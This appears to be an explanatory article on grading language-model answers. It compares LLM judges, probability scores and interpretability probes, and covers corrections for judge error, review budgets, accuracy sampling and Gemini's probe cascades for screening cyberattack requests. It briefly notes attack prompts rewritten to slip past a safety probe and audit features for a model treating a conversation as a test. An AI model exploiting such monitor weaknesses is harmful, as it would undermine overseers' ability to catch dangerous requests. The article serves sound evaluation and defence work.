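# Combining answer judges with interpretability signals in AI evaluation

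## What answer judges and internal signals measure

Evaluators test a language model by asking it questions and deciding which of its answers are right. If the answers are short and have a fixed form, a program can compare them with an answer key. Free-form answers need a reader, and to save money evaluators often use another language model, called the answer judge or just the judge. The judge reads the question and the answer and returns a verdict, such as Yes for correct or No for incorrect.

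A model computes large arrays of numbers as it processes text, and researchers have found that these numbers often contain information about whether an answer is correct. An internal signal is any score or description derived from these numbers instead of from the model's written output.

Scores from answer judges and internal signals can both run from 0 to 1, so they can be averaged as if they measured the same quantity. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package for detecting false model output that does roughly this. It can take a weighted average of judge scores, scores from the answering model's token probabilities and measures of consistency across repeated answers. Such an average may well predict errors, but it is harder to say what it measures, since its components come from different sources and may measure different things.

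### One answer through the pipeline

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked "What is 14 x 14?" and answers 197 instead of 196. A separate prompt then asks the same model whether the answer is correct, Yes or No only, and the model assigns a probability of 0.86 to Yes. An evaluation that relied on this verdict would count the wrong answer as correct.

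A probe computes a score from the model's hidden states, also called activations. These are the vectors that each layer computes for every token (a word or piece of a word), typically with a few thousand numbers each in models of this size. Lu saves the hidden state at the last token of "197", before the judging prompt appears, and computes the probe score from it. Whoever writes up the results might then report the share of Yes verdicts, an average probe score, or both.

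In Lu's example, the model grades itself. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, also use self-grading, with three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems. Other pipelines use a separate judge sparingly. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper on a training method, first checks answers to its mathematics and search tasks against the answer key by symbolic or exact match. The judge, gpt-5.6-luna, grades only the answers the matcher cannot settle, such as a correct answer worded differently from the key. For one benchmark with long free-form answers, the judge does all the grading.

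A bare Yes hides how close the call was. Before the judge writes its verdict it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an evaluator with access to those probabilities can compute

p(Yes) = P(Yes tokens) / [P(Yes tokens) + P(No tokens)].

If the Yes tokens get a total probability of 0.60, the No tokens 0.20 and all other tokens the remaining 0.20, then p(Yes) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Gulati and Wunder class p(Yes) as a black-box score because some commercial interfaces expose token probabilities, while Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, count it as latent information. Because p(Yes) is the judge's verdict before rounding, it makes sense to group it with answer judges rather than internal signals.

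### Judging with and without a reference

A reference-based judge receives the question, the answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers match. A reference-free judge has no reference answer, so it must rely on what it learned in training or work out the problem itself.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reviews evidence that judges give too much credit to wrong answers when they have no reference answer. Girrbach and colleagues found similar generosity in quality ratings. On a ten-point scale, some strong judges gave average ratings between 7 and 8 to responses that the dataset marks as the worse of a pair. The ratings were also inconsistent. When 12 judge models rated responses ten times each, with some randomness in the output, even the most consistent judges gave their own most common rating less than 80% of the time.

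A reference answer helps a judge but introduces its own errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that if the reference omits a legitimate answer, the judge misses it too. Judges also do not always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether 13 judges still graded by the reference they were given. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the substitute was a random answer of the same type. Judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the substitute. The drop almost disappeared when the substitute agreed with what the judge would have answered. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the same SciQ test, so newer judges may largely avoid the problem. But a judge given a reference can still rely partly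 on what it learned in training, which matters most when the answer key is newer than its training data.

### Probes and features

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. The simplest is linear. Write *h* for the hidden state at a chosen layer and token; the probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

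score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

To train the probe, researchers run the model on many answers whose correctness they already know, save *h* each time, and adjust the weights *w* and the constant *b* until right answers score high and wrong ones score low. The language model does not change. They then test the probe on answers not used in training. This method is logistic regression. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applies it in this form to models that grade computer programs. Gulati and Wunder use a slightly more complex probe, a small neural network that reads 32 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens).

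What such a probe can mean depends partly on where it is placed. Lu's probe reads the evaluated model at the end of its answer. Gulati and Wunder's probe reads the judging pass just before the verdict, when the hidden state already reflects the question, the answer and the grading instructions. These placements are easy to confuse when one model both answers and judges. They also require different access, since a probe on the evaluated model needs that model's internals, while a probe on a separate judge needs only the judge's.

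The other choice is which label to train the probe on. Gulati and Wunder train their probe on the judging pass to predict whether the answer is right. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, also read a judge's hidden states, but train the probe to predict whether the judge's verdict is right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, train probes on small models to reproduce the scores of a larger judge, so their labels come from that judge rather than from an answer key.

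Some internal signals are not fitted to right and wrong answers. For example, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a type of network, to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. They then label a direction by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and the labelled direction is called a feature. A label such as "arithmetic" or "text that resembles an exam" is an interpretation and can be wrong. A feature's activity is not a grade but a typical audit signal, which an auditor uses to raise or examine a concern, such as that the model treated a conversation as a test.

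### Three questions about 1,000 answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly. A judge passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Judge says Yes | Judge says No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Of the answers, 700 are correct. That count is based only on the reference labels, which come from an answer key, a test suite or human experts.

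Whether a verdict is correct is a separate question from whether the answer is correct. The judge gives 840 correct verdicts, passing 630 right answers and failing 210 wrong ones. Its Yes verdicts are more reliable than its No verdicts, with 630 of 720 correct (87.5%) compared with 210 of 280 (75%). Campos and colleagues distinguish answer correctness from verdict correctness in their work on code, where a model that rejects a faulty program has produced a correct verdict on an incorrect program. For the 210 such cases in the table, a score for answer correctness should be low and a score for verdict correctness should be high.

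The table does not show how the model produced each answer. A model might have computed an answer or recalled it from a leaked copy of the test, and the answer would be equally right. Evidence about the process can change what an evaluator concludes from a score, such as whether 70% on this test predicts anything about the next one, but an answer of 197 for 14 × 14 is wrong however the model produced it.

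### Ranking and calibration

Studies of p(Yes) and of probes mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

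The Yes/No verdicts in the table also have an AUROC. The probability that a random right answer gets Yes and a random wrong one gets No is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. The two answers get the same verdict with probability 0.34, and AUROC counts half of these ties, or 0.17, for a total of 0.80. Because so many pairs tie, Yes/No verdicts rank answers only coarsely, so Gulati and Wunder compare their probe with p(Yes) instead. Across their six combinations of model and dataset, p(Yes) had an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.87.

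A score is calibrated if it matches the probability that an answer is right, so that 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are right. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers score 0.9 and 80% of those are right, while the other 400 score 0.5 and 55% are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

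Good calibration doesn't imply a high AUROC, or the reverse. Giving every one of these 1,000 answers a score of 0.70 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.5). Halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC. Which property matters depends on how the scores are used. Gulati and Wunder note that only the order of the scores matters when picking out the lowest-scoring answers for a person to check. Calibration matters when someone reads a score of 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance that the answer is correct.

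That second use is common with judges, but their stated confidence is a poor basis for it. Radharapu and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on the correctness part of the benchmark family that supplied their probe's training data. The calibration error was 0.131 for the confidence the judge stated in words and 0.025 for their probe on the same judge. Calibration also depends on the kind of data. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark that they had not trained on, the order reversed, with errors of 0.045 for the stated confidence and 0.067 for the probe.

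### Correcting a judge's pass rate

The judge in the example passes 720 answers, so its uncorrected verdicts put the model's accuracy at 72%, when the true figure is 70%. The difference is small only because the judge passes 90 wrong answers and rejects 70 correct ones, and these errors nearly cancel.

The cancellation depends on the model's true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a judge with these error rates and shows that its raw pass rate is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. A model that is right 50% of the time would get a pass rate of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would get 84%, so the judge would shrink the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

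If the error rates are known, simple algebra undoes the damage. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the steps and credits the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Let θ be the true share of right answers. The judge's passes come from right answers that it accepts and wrong answers that it fails to reject:

0.72 = 0.90 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ).

Statisticians call the 0.90 the judge's sensitivity. The share of wrong answers it correctly rejects, here 0.70, is its specificity. Solving for θ gives

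θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to remember: the result is the pass rate minus the false-pass rate, all divided by the difference between the true-pass and false-pass rates. Both forms require the judge to pass right answers more often than wrong ones. As the true-pass and false-pass rates get closer, small errors in the inputs cause much larger errors in the result.

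The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose an evaluator estimated the two rates from 100 right and 100 wrong answers labeled by humans. The interval formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend would then give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 80% around the corrected 70%. An interval based on the 1,000 verdicts alone would extend only about three points on either side, but it would leave out the uncertainty in the two estimated rates.

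Those 200 labels are essential. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that any question about the judge itself needs either trusted labels or varied wordings of its instructions, and recommends reporting false-accept and false-reject rates separately. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, shows why a single agreement rate is not enough. Its judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but in nearly all the disagreements the judge failed answers that people accepted. As a result, the judge passed 62.1% of the answers, while the humans passed 72.0%.

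A judge that always marks too low can still correlate perfectly with human experts, as Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judge's Verdict*. They compared 54 judges with three experts on each of 1,994 items. Of the 36 judges that passed their correlation test, only 27 also passed a test of actual agreement. A probe that agrees with the judge can't replace the labels either, since both may be wrong about the same answers.

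The labels must also come from similar data. The rate at which the judge passes right answers must be the same in both sets, and so must the rate at which it passes wrong ones. The share of right answers can differ, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues count as the method's main advantage over alternatives. Suppose a second model is right on only 600 of the 1,000 questions but writes more persuasive wrong answers. The judge passes 540 of its right answers and half of its 400 wrong ones, for a total of 740. Correcting that total with the first model's error rates gives (0.74 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 73%, which wrongly puts the second model ahead of the first.

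*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but both judges in the study were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points. A different correction, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when a judge is this weak on the answers in question.

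Even when the error rates are known exactly, the correction fixes only the total. It shows that about 90 of the 720 passes are wrong, but not which ones. To find them, an evaluator needs a score that ranks individual answers and enough time to check the lowest-ranked ones.

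## Choosing which answers to review: a judge's score against a probe

Gulati and Wunder compare the judge's p(Yes) with the score from a probe on the same model's activations as ways to find likely errors. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each solve problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), then judge their own solutions. A program produces the reference labels by comparing the final answers with the answer key.

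The analysis excludes replies that hit the length limit. This hardly matters in most settings, but it removes 534 of Llama's 5,000 test answers on MATH, so the MATH results cover only the problems that Llama finished.

### Two scores from one judging pass

Both scores are taken just before the model writes its verdict. For the probe, Gulati and Wunder run the judging prompt through the model again and save the output of every attention head at the last token. The heads together produce too many numbers to train a probe reliably on a few thousand labelled answers, so the probe uses only 32 of them.

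To rank the heads, they look for the direction in each head's output that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the head's average output on right and wrong training answers, and Σ for the matrix that describes how the outputs vary within each group. The direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

which pushes the two groups as far apart as possible relative to the spread inside them. Projecting each answer's output onto w gives one number per answer, and the AUROC of those numbers determines the head's rank.

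The outputs of the 32 best heads form a single list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Gulati and Wunder train five small neural networks, differing only in their random starting weights, to predict from this list whether the answer is right. They average the networks' outputs to get the probe score. They select the heads and train the networks on about 6,900 to 7,500 labelled answers per setting, all from the official training sets. They use the same configuration in all six settings, so they could not pick a favourable version for each test.

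For Qwen on GSM8K, the bare Yes/No verdict has an AUROC of 0.582, while p(Yes) from the same pass reaches 0.873, so p(Yes) is a much stronger baseline. Commercial interfaces often return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but recomputing p(Yes) under that limit made almost no difference.

### Errors found on a fixed budget

The review budget is the share of answers that reviewers can check. With a budget of 5%, they check the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. Error recall is the share of all wrong answers that this selection contains. The errors outside it go unreviewed, and a simple identity gives their rate:

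error rate among unreviewed answers = overall error rate × (1 − error recall) / (1 − budget).

The numerator is the share of all answers that are both wrong and unreviewed, and the denominator is the share that is unreviewed.

On GSM8K, Gemma gets 80 of 1,319 problems wrong, an error rate of 6.1%. A 5% budget covers 66 answers. The 66 answers with the lowest p(Yes) include 21 errors, for a recall of 0.263, while the 66 with the lowest probe scores include 39, for a recall of 0.487. The error rates among the remaining 1,253 answers are

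p(Yes): 0.061 × (1 − 0.263) / 0.95 = 4.7%

probe: 0.061 × (1 − 0.487) / 0.95 = 3.3%.

For the same amount of work, reviewers would find 18 more errors with the probe. The higher recall and the lower remaining error rate are the same result, since each can be calculated from the other, given the review budget and the overall error rate.

The table gives the results for all six settings at a 5% budget. The third column shows the recall a perfect score would achieve, which depends only on the budget and the error rate.

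| Model and dataset | Error rate | Highest possible recall | Recall with p(Yes) | Recall with probe | Fall in unreviewed error rate, probe against p(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82.5% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 1.44 points |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 8.1% | 61.7% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 0.80 points |
| Llama, GSM8K | 17.8% | 27.9% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 2.01 points |
| Gemma, MATH | 18.4% | 27.2% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 1.06 points |
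| Qwen, MATH | 27.0% | 18.5% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 0.38 points |
| Llama, MATH | 49.4% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 1.08 points |

The probe finds more errors than p(Yes) in every setting, and all six 95% confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero, without adjustment for multiple comparisons. The recall gains on MATH look small partly because Llama gets about half of its answers wrong, so even a perfect ranking could place only about a tenth of the errors within a 5% review budget. Nearly all of the 223 answers that the probe selects for Llama on MATH are wrong, compared with about four in five of those that p(Yes) selects.

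The advantage is less consistent at larger budgets. At 10%, the probe is still ahead in all six settings, but only four of the differences are statistically clear. At 20%, there is no clear difference for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K, though the probe stays ahead on MATH.

### Why AUROC can hide the gain

At a 5% review budget on GSM8K, the probe finds 43 of Qwen's 107 errors and p(Yes) finds 33. An evaluator who compared only AUROC would see no reason to use the probe, because its AUROC is 0.858, slightly below the 0.873 of p(Yes), and the difference is within the margin of error.

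This is because AUROC measures the whole ranking. Moving an error from 900th place to 600th, past 300 right answers, raises AUROC exactly as much as moving it from 310th to 10th, past 300 right answers, but only the second move brings the error into a review of the top 66 answers.

Gulati and Wunder make the connection exact. If *e* is the overall error rate, then

average error recall over all budgets from 0 to 100% = e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC.

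For Qwen on GSM8K, this average is about 83% with the probe and 84% with p(Yes). The average weights budgets of 5% and 80% equally, so recall at 5% is a more useful comparison for a team that can check only one answer in twenty.

### Rerunning answers instead of reviewing them

A low score can also be a reason to have the model retry a problem. In two more experiments on GSM8K, Gulati and Wunder had the model make five new attempts at selected problems and took the most common answer. Doing this for every problem raised Llama's accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%, correcting 120 wrong answers but making 28 right answers wrong. Gemma had less room to improve and rose from 94.2% to 95.1%, with 19 answers corrected and 7 made wrong.

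Rerunning only 10% of the problems takes an average of 1.5 attempts per problem, compared with 6 for rerunning everything. Extra attempts help on average, so rerunning even a random 10% would improve accuracy, and a score should be compared with random selection using the same number of attempts. Choosing problems with the probe gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random, by 2.20 percentage points for Llama and 0.89 for Gemma. The probe also beat p(Yes) by 1.22 points for Llama, whose judge is weak, but the two scores gave the same accuracy for Gemma.

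Much of this gain did not require activations. Gulati and Wunder trained another detector on seven surface features of the written solution, such as its length and number of digits. Selecting problems with this detector beat random selection by 1.21 points for Llama and 0.59 for Gemma, more than half the probe's gain in both cases.

A correctness score is also an imperfect guide to which problems are worth rerunning, because a model that misreads a problem may misread it five more times. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) raises a similar objection to ranking answers for human review only by their chance of being wrong. It proposes also considering the harm an error would do, the cost of checking it and whether a reviewer could act on it. In the paper's benchmark, the two rankings nearly tied at a 20% review budget on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The ranking that included these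 factors did better on a second measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

### Moving the probe to another dataset

So far the probe's training and test answers came from the same dataset. Gulati and Wunder also trained it on each dataset and tested it on the other, with these AUROCs:

| Model | Test dataset | p(Yes) | Probe trained on the same dataset | Probe trained on the other dataset |
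|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Gemma | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Qwen | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Llama | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

The transferred probe does worse than the one trained on the test dataset in all six cases, and worse than p(Yes) in all but Llama on GSM8K. Gulati and Wunder therefore recommend p(Yes) as the fallback when there are no labelled answers from the new setting.

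The experiment cannot show what caused the drop, because the dataset, numerical precision and reply limit all changed together. The models ran with 16-bit weights and a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply for GSM8K, and with 8-bit weights and a limit of 4,096 for MATH.

Gulati and Wunder tried to make the probes less dependent on surface features by subtracting from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the seven text features. After this step, the probes trained on GSM8K lost even more accuracy on MATH, and the one for Llama fell to an AUROC of 0.448, worse than guessing. The text features probably relate to the activations differently in the two datasets, so a subtraction fitted on one would add errors on the other. The detector that used only the text features was much more stable, losing at most 0.030 in any transfer.

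### Giving the output signals labels too

The text-feature detector's results also cast doubt on the main comparison. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while p(Yes) used none. With the same labels, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.717 for Llama on GSM8K and 0.780 on MATH using only seven text features, compared with about 0.70 for p(Yes) on both. So at least for Llama, some of the probe's lead could come from the labels rather than from special information in the activations. Gulati and Wunder accept that a fairer test would train a classifier on p(Yes) and other output signals with the same labels. The probe may also be detecting whether the model judges its answer correct, a judgment that usually agrees with the answer key.

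Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran a test of this kind on questions about company filings. The models were Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Wang compared three scores:

- P(True), which is the same kind of self-grade as p(Yes), with the words True and False
- a classifier trained on P(True) and three scores from the answer's token probabilities
- a linear probe trained on the same labels as that classifier.

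Unlike Gulati and Wunder's probe, this one uses hidden states from the answer itself, averaged over all its tokens. On FinQA, the larger of two datasets, the scores found these shares of all errors at a 20% budget:

| Model | P(True) | Trained output signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 38% | 44% |

How much of the probe's lead over P(True) the labels explain depends on the model. For Qwen, training on the output signals adds only one point, and the probe keeps nearly all of its lead. For Gemma, the probe loses about half of its lead, and for Llama it loses all of it.

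The two scores also find different kinds of error, which the totals don't show. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. By this measure, 19% of Qwen's answers on FinQA were both confident and wrong. At a 20% review budget, the probe found 40% of these errors and the trained output signals found 25%. Even for Llama, where the two scores tied overall, the probe found 26% of the confident errors and the output signals found 11%. A team worried about confident errors would have reason to prefer the probe despite the tie.

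The result was weaker on TAT-QA, the other set of financial questions, where the probe and the trained output signals were statistically indistinguishable over all answers. Applying a probe trained on one dataset to the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, typically to below that of the output signals. Wang used the same numerical precision and reply limit throughout, so this drop is better evidence than the GSM8K and MATH experiment that a change of dataset alone can worsen a probe's performance.

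### Estimating accuracy from reviewed answers

If a score is good at picking out wrong answers, the answers it selects are a poor sample for estimating the model's accuracy. Suppose a probe flags 50 of 1,000 answers as likely to be wrong, and reviewers find that 30 of them are. The error rate among the flagged answers is 60%, but reviewers can't infer much about the other 950 from these labels alone. If none of those were wrong, the overall error rate would be 3%, and if all of them were, it would be 98%.

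To estimate the number of errors in the remaining 950 answers, the reviewers check a random 100 of them and find 8 errors. Scaling up gives 0.08 × 950 = 76 errors, and adding the 30 known ones gives 106, for an estimated error rate of 10.6%. Pooling the 150 reviewed answers would give 38/150, or about 25%, which is also far too high because the flagged answers make up a third of the sample but only a twentieth of all answers.

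Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the general method. Divide the answers into groups by score, take a random sample from each group, and weight each group's result by its share of all answers:

estimated accuracy = Σ (group's share of all answers × accuracy in the group's sample).

The score does not have to be calibrated, or even accurate. A poor score makes the groups less useful but does not bias the estimate, because the sampling within each group is random.

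The estimate still has a margin of error. Write N_j for the number of answers in group j, n_j for the number sampled and s_j² for the variance of correctness within the group. The variance of the estimate is

Σ (N_j / N)² × (1 − n_j / N_j) × s_j² / n_j.

The flagged group adds nothing to the sampling variance because the reviewers checked all of it. The other group adds 0.95² × (1 − 100/950) × 0.074/100, or about 0.0006. The standard error is the square root of this, about 2.5 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 6% to 15%.

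Using a third of the labels on a twentieth of the answers is a good way to find errors, but it measures accuracy poorly. A plain random sample of 150 answers would have found only about 16 errors, compared with the 38 found here, though its standard error would have been slightly smaller, at about 2.3 points.

Choi and colleagues found the same tension in simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. When they split 200 labels equally among the groups, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 points. Splitting the labels in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points, slightly below the roughly 2.8 expected from a plain random sample.

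The score can also set each answer's chance of selection, as in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025). Unequal chances would bias an ordinary average of the labels, so the paper uses a reweighted average to correct for them. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) combines grouping with a measure of how much a second model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It reports needing 22.9% fewer expert labels on average than uniform sampling for the same precision.

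Labels can also be more useful for measuring accuracy directly than for correcting a judge. The earlier judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it grades a model with 70% accuracy, Choi and colleagues' formula implies that correcting its pass rate takes about 1.6 times as many labels as getting the same precision from a random sample, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. They tested 56 pairings of an answering model with a different model as judge, and using the judge saved labels in only six. On a second benchmark, with questions about images, it saved labels in none. These were all multiple-choice questions, so the result could differ for long answers, which take people much longer to check.

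### A probe and a prompted classifier in Gemini

In the experiments so far, a score determines which answers get a resource-intensive check. Google DeepMind has used the same approach to screen requests to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini already computes its hidden states as it processes a request, so running a probe on them takes very little extra compute. The alternative is a prompted classifier, a language model instructed to classify the request as an attack or not.

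A probe and a prompted classifier can work together as a cascade. The probe scores every request. The system treats requests with very low scores as harmless and those with very high scores as attacks. It sends the rest to the prompted classifier, which makes the final decision.

Kramár and colleagues compare the methods by a weighted error rate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a system that often blocked harmless requests would be unusable. As prompted classifiers, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 2.21%. The probe chosen for further study had an error of 2.64%, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and its error was lowest when about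 8% of requests went to Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Whether a probe alone can beat the language models depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. Kramár and colleagues write that their best probe outperforms all the language models, but in their main results both Flash and Pro do better than every probe. When missed attacks count a fifth as much, the chosen probe does best, with a weighted error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The weighted error can also hide serious weaknesses. The chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look harmless, and Flash missed 21%.

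Probes for Gemini also had trouble with new kinds of input. A simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A redesigned probe, still trained without long prompts, missed only 3%. A better design can therefore sometimes make up for a gap in the training data.

The labels in this work record whether a request is an attack, so the figures do not show how well a similar pair would grade answers. An evaluator who adapted the cascade for grading would also need to check a random sample of the answers with very high and very low probe scores, since the second model would never see them.

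## Whether the answer is right and whether the verdict can be trusted

The scores compared so far rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. A team that uses a judge also needs to know which of the judge's verdicts are likely to be wrong, and a score that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other. For example, when a judge rejects a function that crashes on an empty list, the function is wrong but the verdict is right.

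Campos and colleagues train and test predictors for both targets. A program counts as correct if it passes every test in the benchmark's test suite, which gives four possible cases:

| Program | Verdict | Program correctness | Verdict correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Fails | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Passes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Fails | No | 0 | 1 |

The two targets are identical for every Yes verdict and opposite for every No verdict.

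The study uses two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model writes ten programs per problem and then judges its own programs, answering Yes or No without reasoning first. The problems come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks that use software libraries. The models also write C++ and Java programs for some LiveCodeBench problems, so that languages can be compared on the same problems.

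Neither model judges its own code well. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the acceptance rate for passing programs and the rejection rate for failing ones) ranges from 57% to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also make different kinds of errors. The published rates imply that Qwen3-Coder accepts about 65% of failing programs on BigCodeBench, while gpt-oss rejects about half of the passing programs on LiveCodeBench.

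### Six predictors that do not run the code

The simplest predictor is the model's confidence. For program correctness, this is the probability of Yes. For verdict correctness, it is the probability of whichever answer the model gives, so a confident No gets a low score for program correctness and a high score for verdict correctness.

EigenScore compares the hidden states at the ends of several programs a model wrote for the same problem. The assumption is that a model that can solve a problem will write similar solutions each time. EigenScore gives one score per problem, so it can't rank different programs for the same problem.

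Two other predictors estimate correctness from hidden states. The first is a linear probe on the state just before the verdict. Campos and colleagues train a separate probe for each target. The second is linear artificial tomography (LAT), which they use only for program correctness. LAT uses hidden states from a separate prompt that presents the problem and the program, not from the judging pass. For each of many problems, it computes the difference between the hidden states for a passing and a failing program, then finds the main direction of these differences. A program's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction.

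The last two predictors come from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary probe may learn a pattern that tracks correctness only in its training data. Huang and colleagues expected more reliable predictions from the part of the hidden state that the model uses to produce its answer. They tested this on five language tasks with altered inputs, such as a price-range question with lira signs instead of dollar signs. On the altered inputs, their best method improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

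To find the corresponding part for code, Campos and colleagues run the judge on two programs, a base and a source. They copy part of the source's hidden state into the base run and let that run finish. If the base run now ends with the source's verdict, the copied part controls the verdict. The edited state is

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base),

where the matrix R contains six directions and R Rᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. Training adjusts R until the swap changes the verdict when the two programs' verdicts differ and leaves it alone when they agree. The six directions define a subspace, a small slice of the full hidden state.

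The value probe is a logistic regression on a program's six coordinates in this subspace. For verdict correctness, its score is |p(Yes) − ½|, so a clear Yes and a clear No both count as trustworthy. Counterfactual simulation instead copies these coordinates into 16 other runs and measures how consistently the resulting verdicts match the program's.

### Changing the language or the benchmark

The table shows AUROC for verdict correctness. LCB is LiveCodeBench, BCB is BigCodeBench, and an arrow means the predictor was fitted on the first benchmark and tested on the second. The last two columns are averages over the three programming languages. Differences below 0.02 mean little, since rerunning the same configuration on another machine can change a result by that much.

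| Model and predictor | LCB | LCB → BCB | BCB | BCB → LCB | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder, counterfactual simulation | 0.692 | 0.453 | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.759 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.579 | 0.695 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
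| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.544 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.779 | 0.572 | 0.601 | 0.556 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
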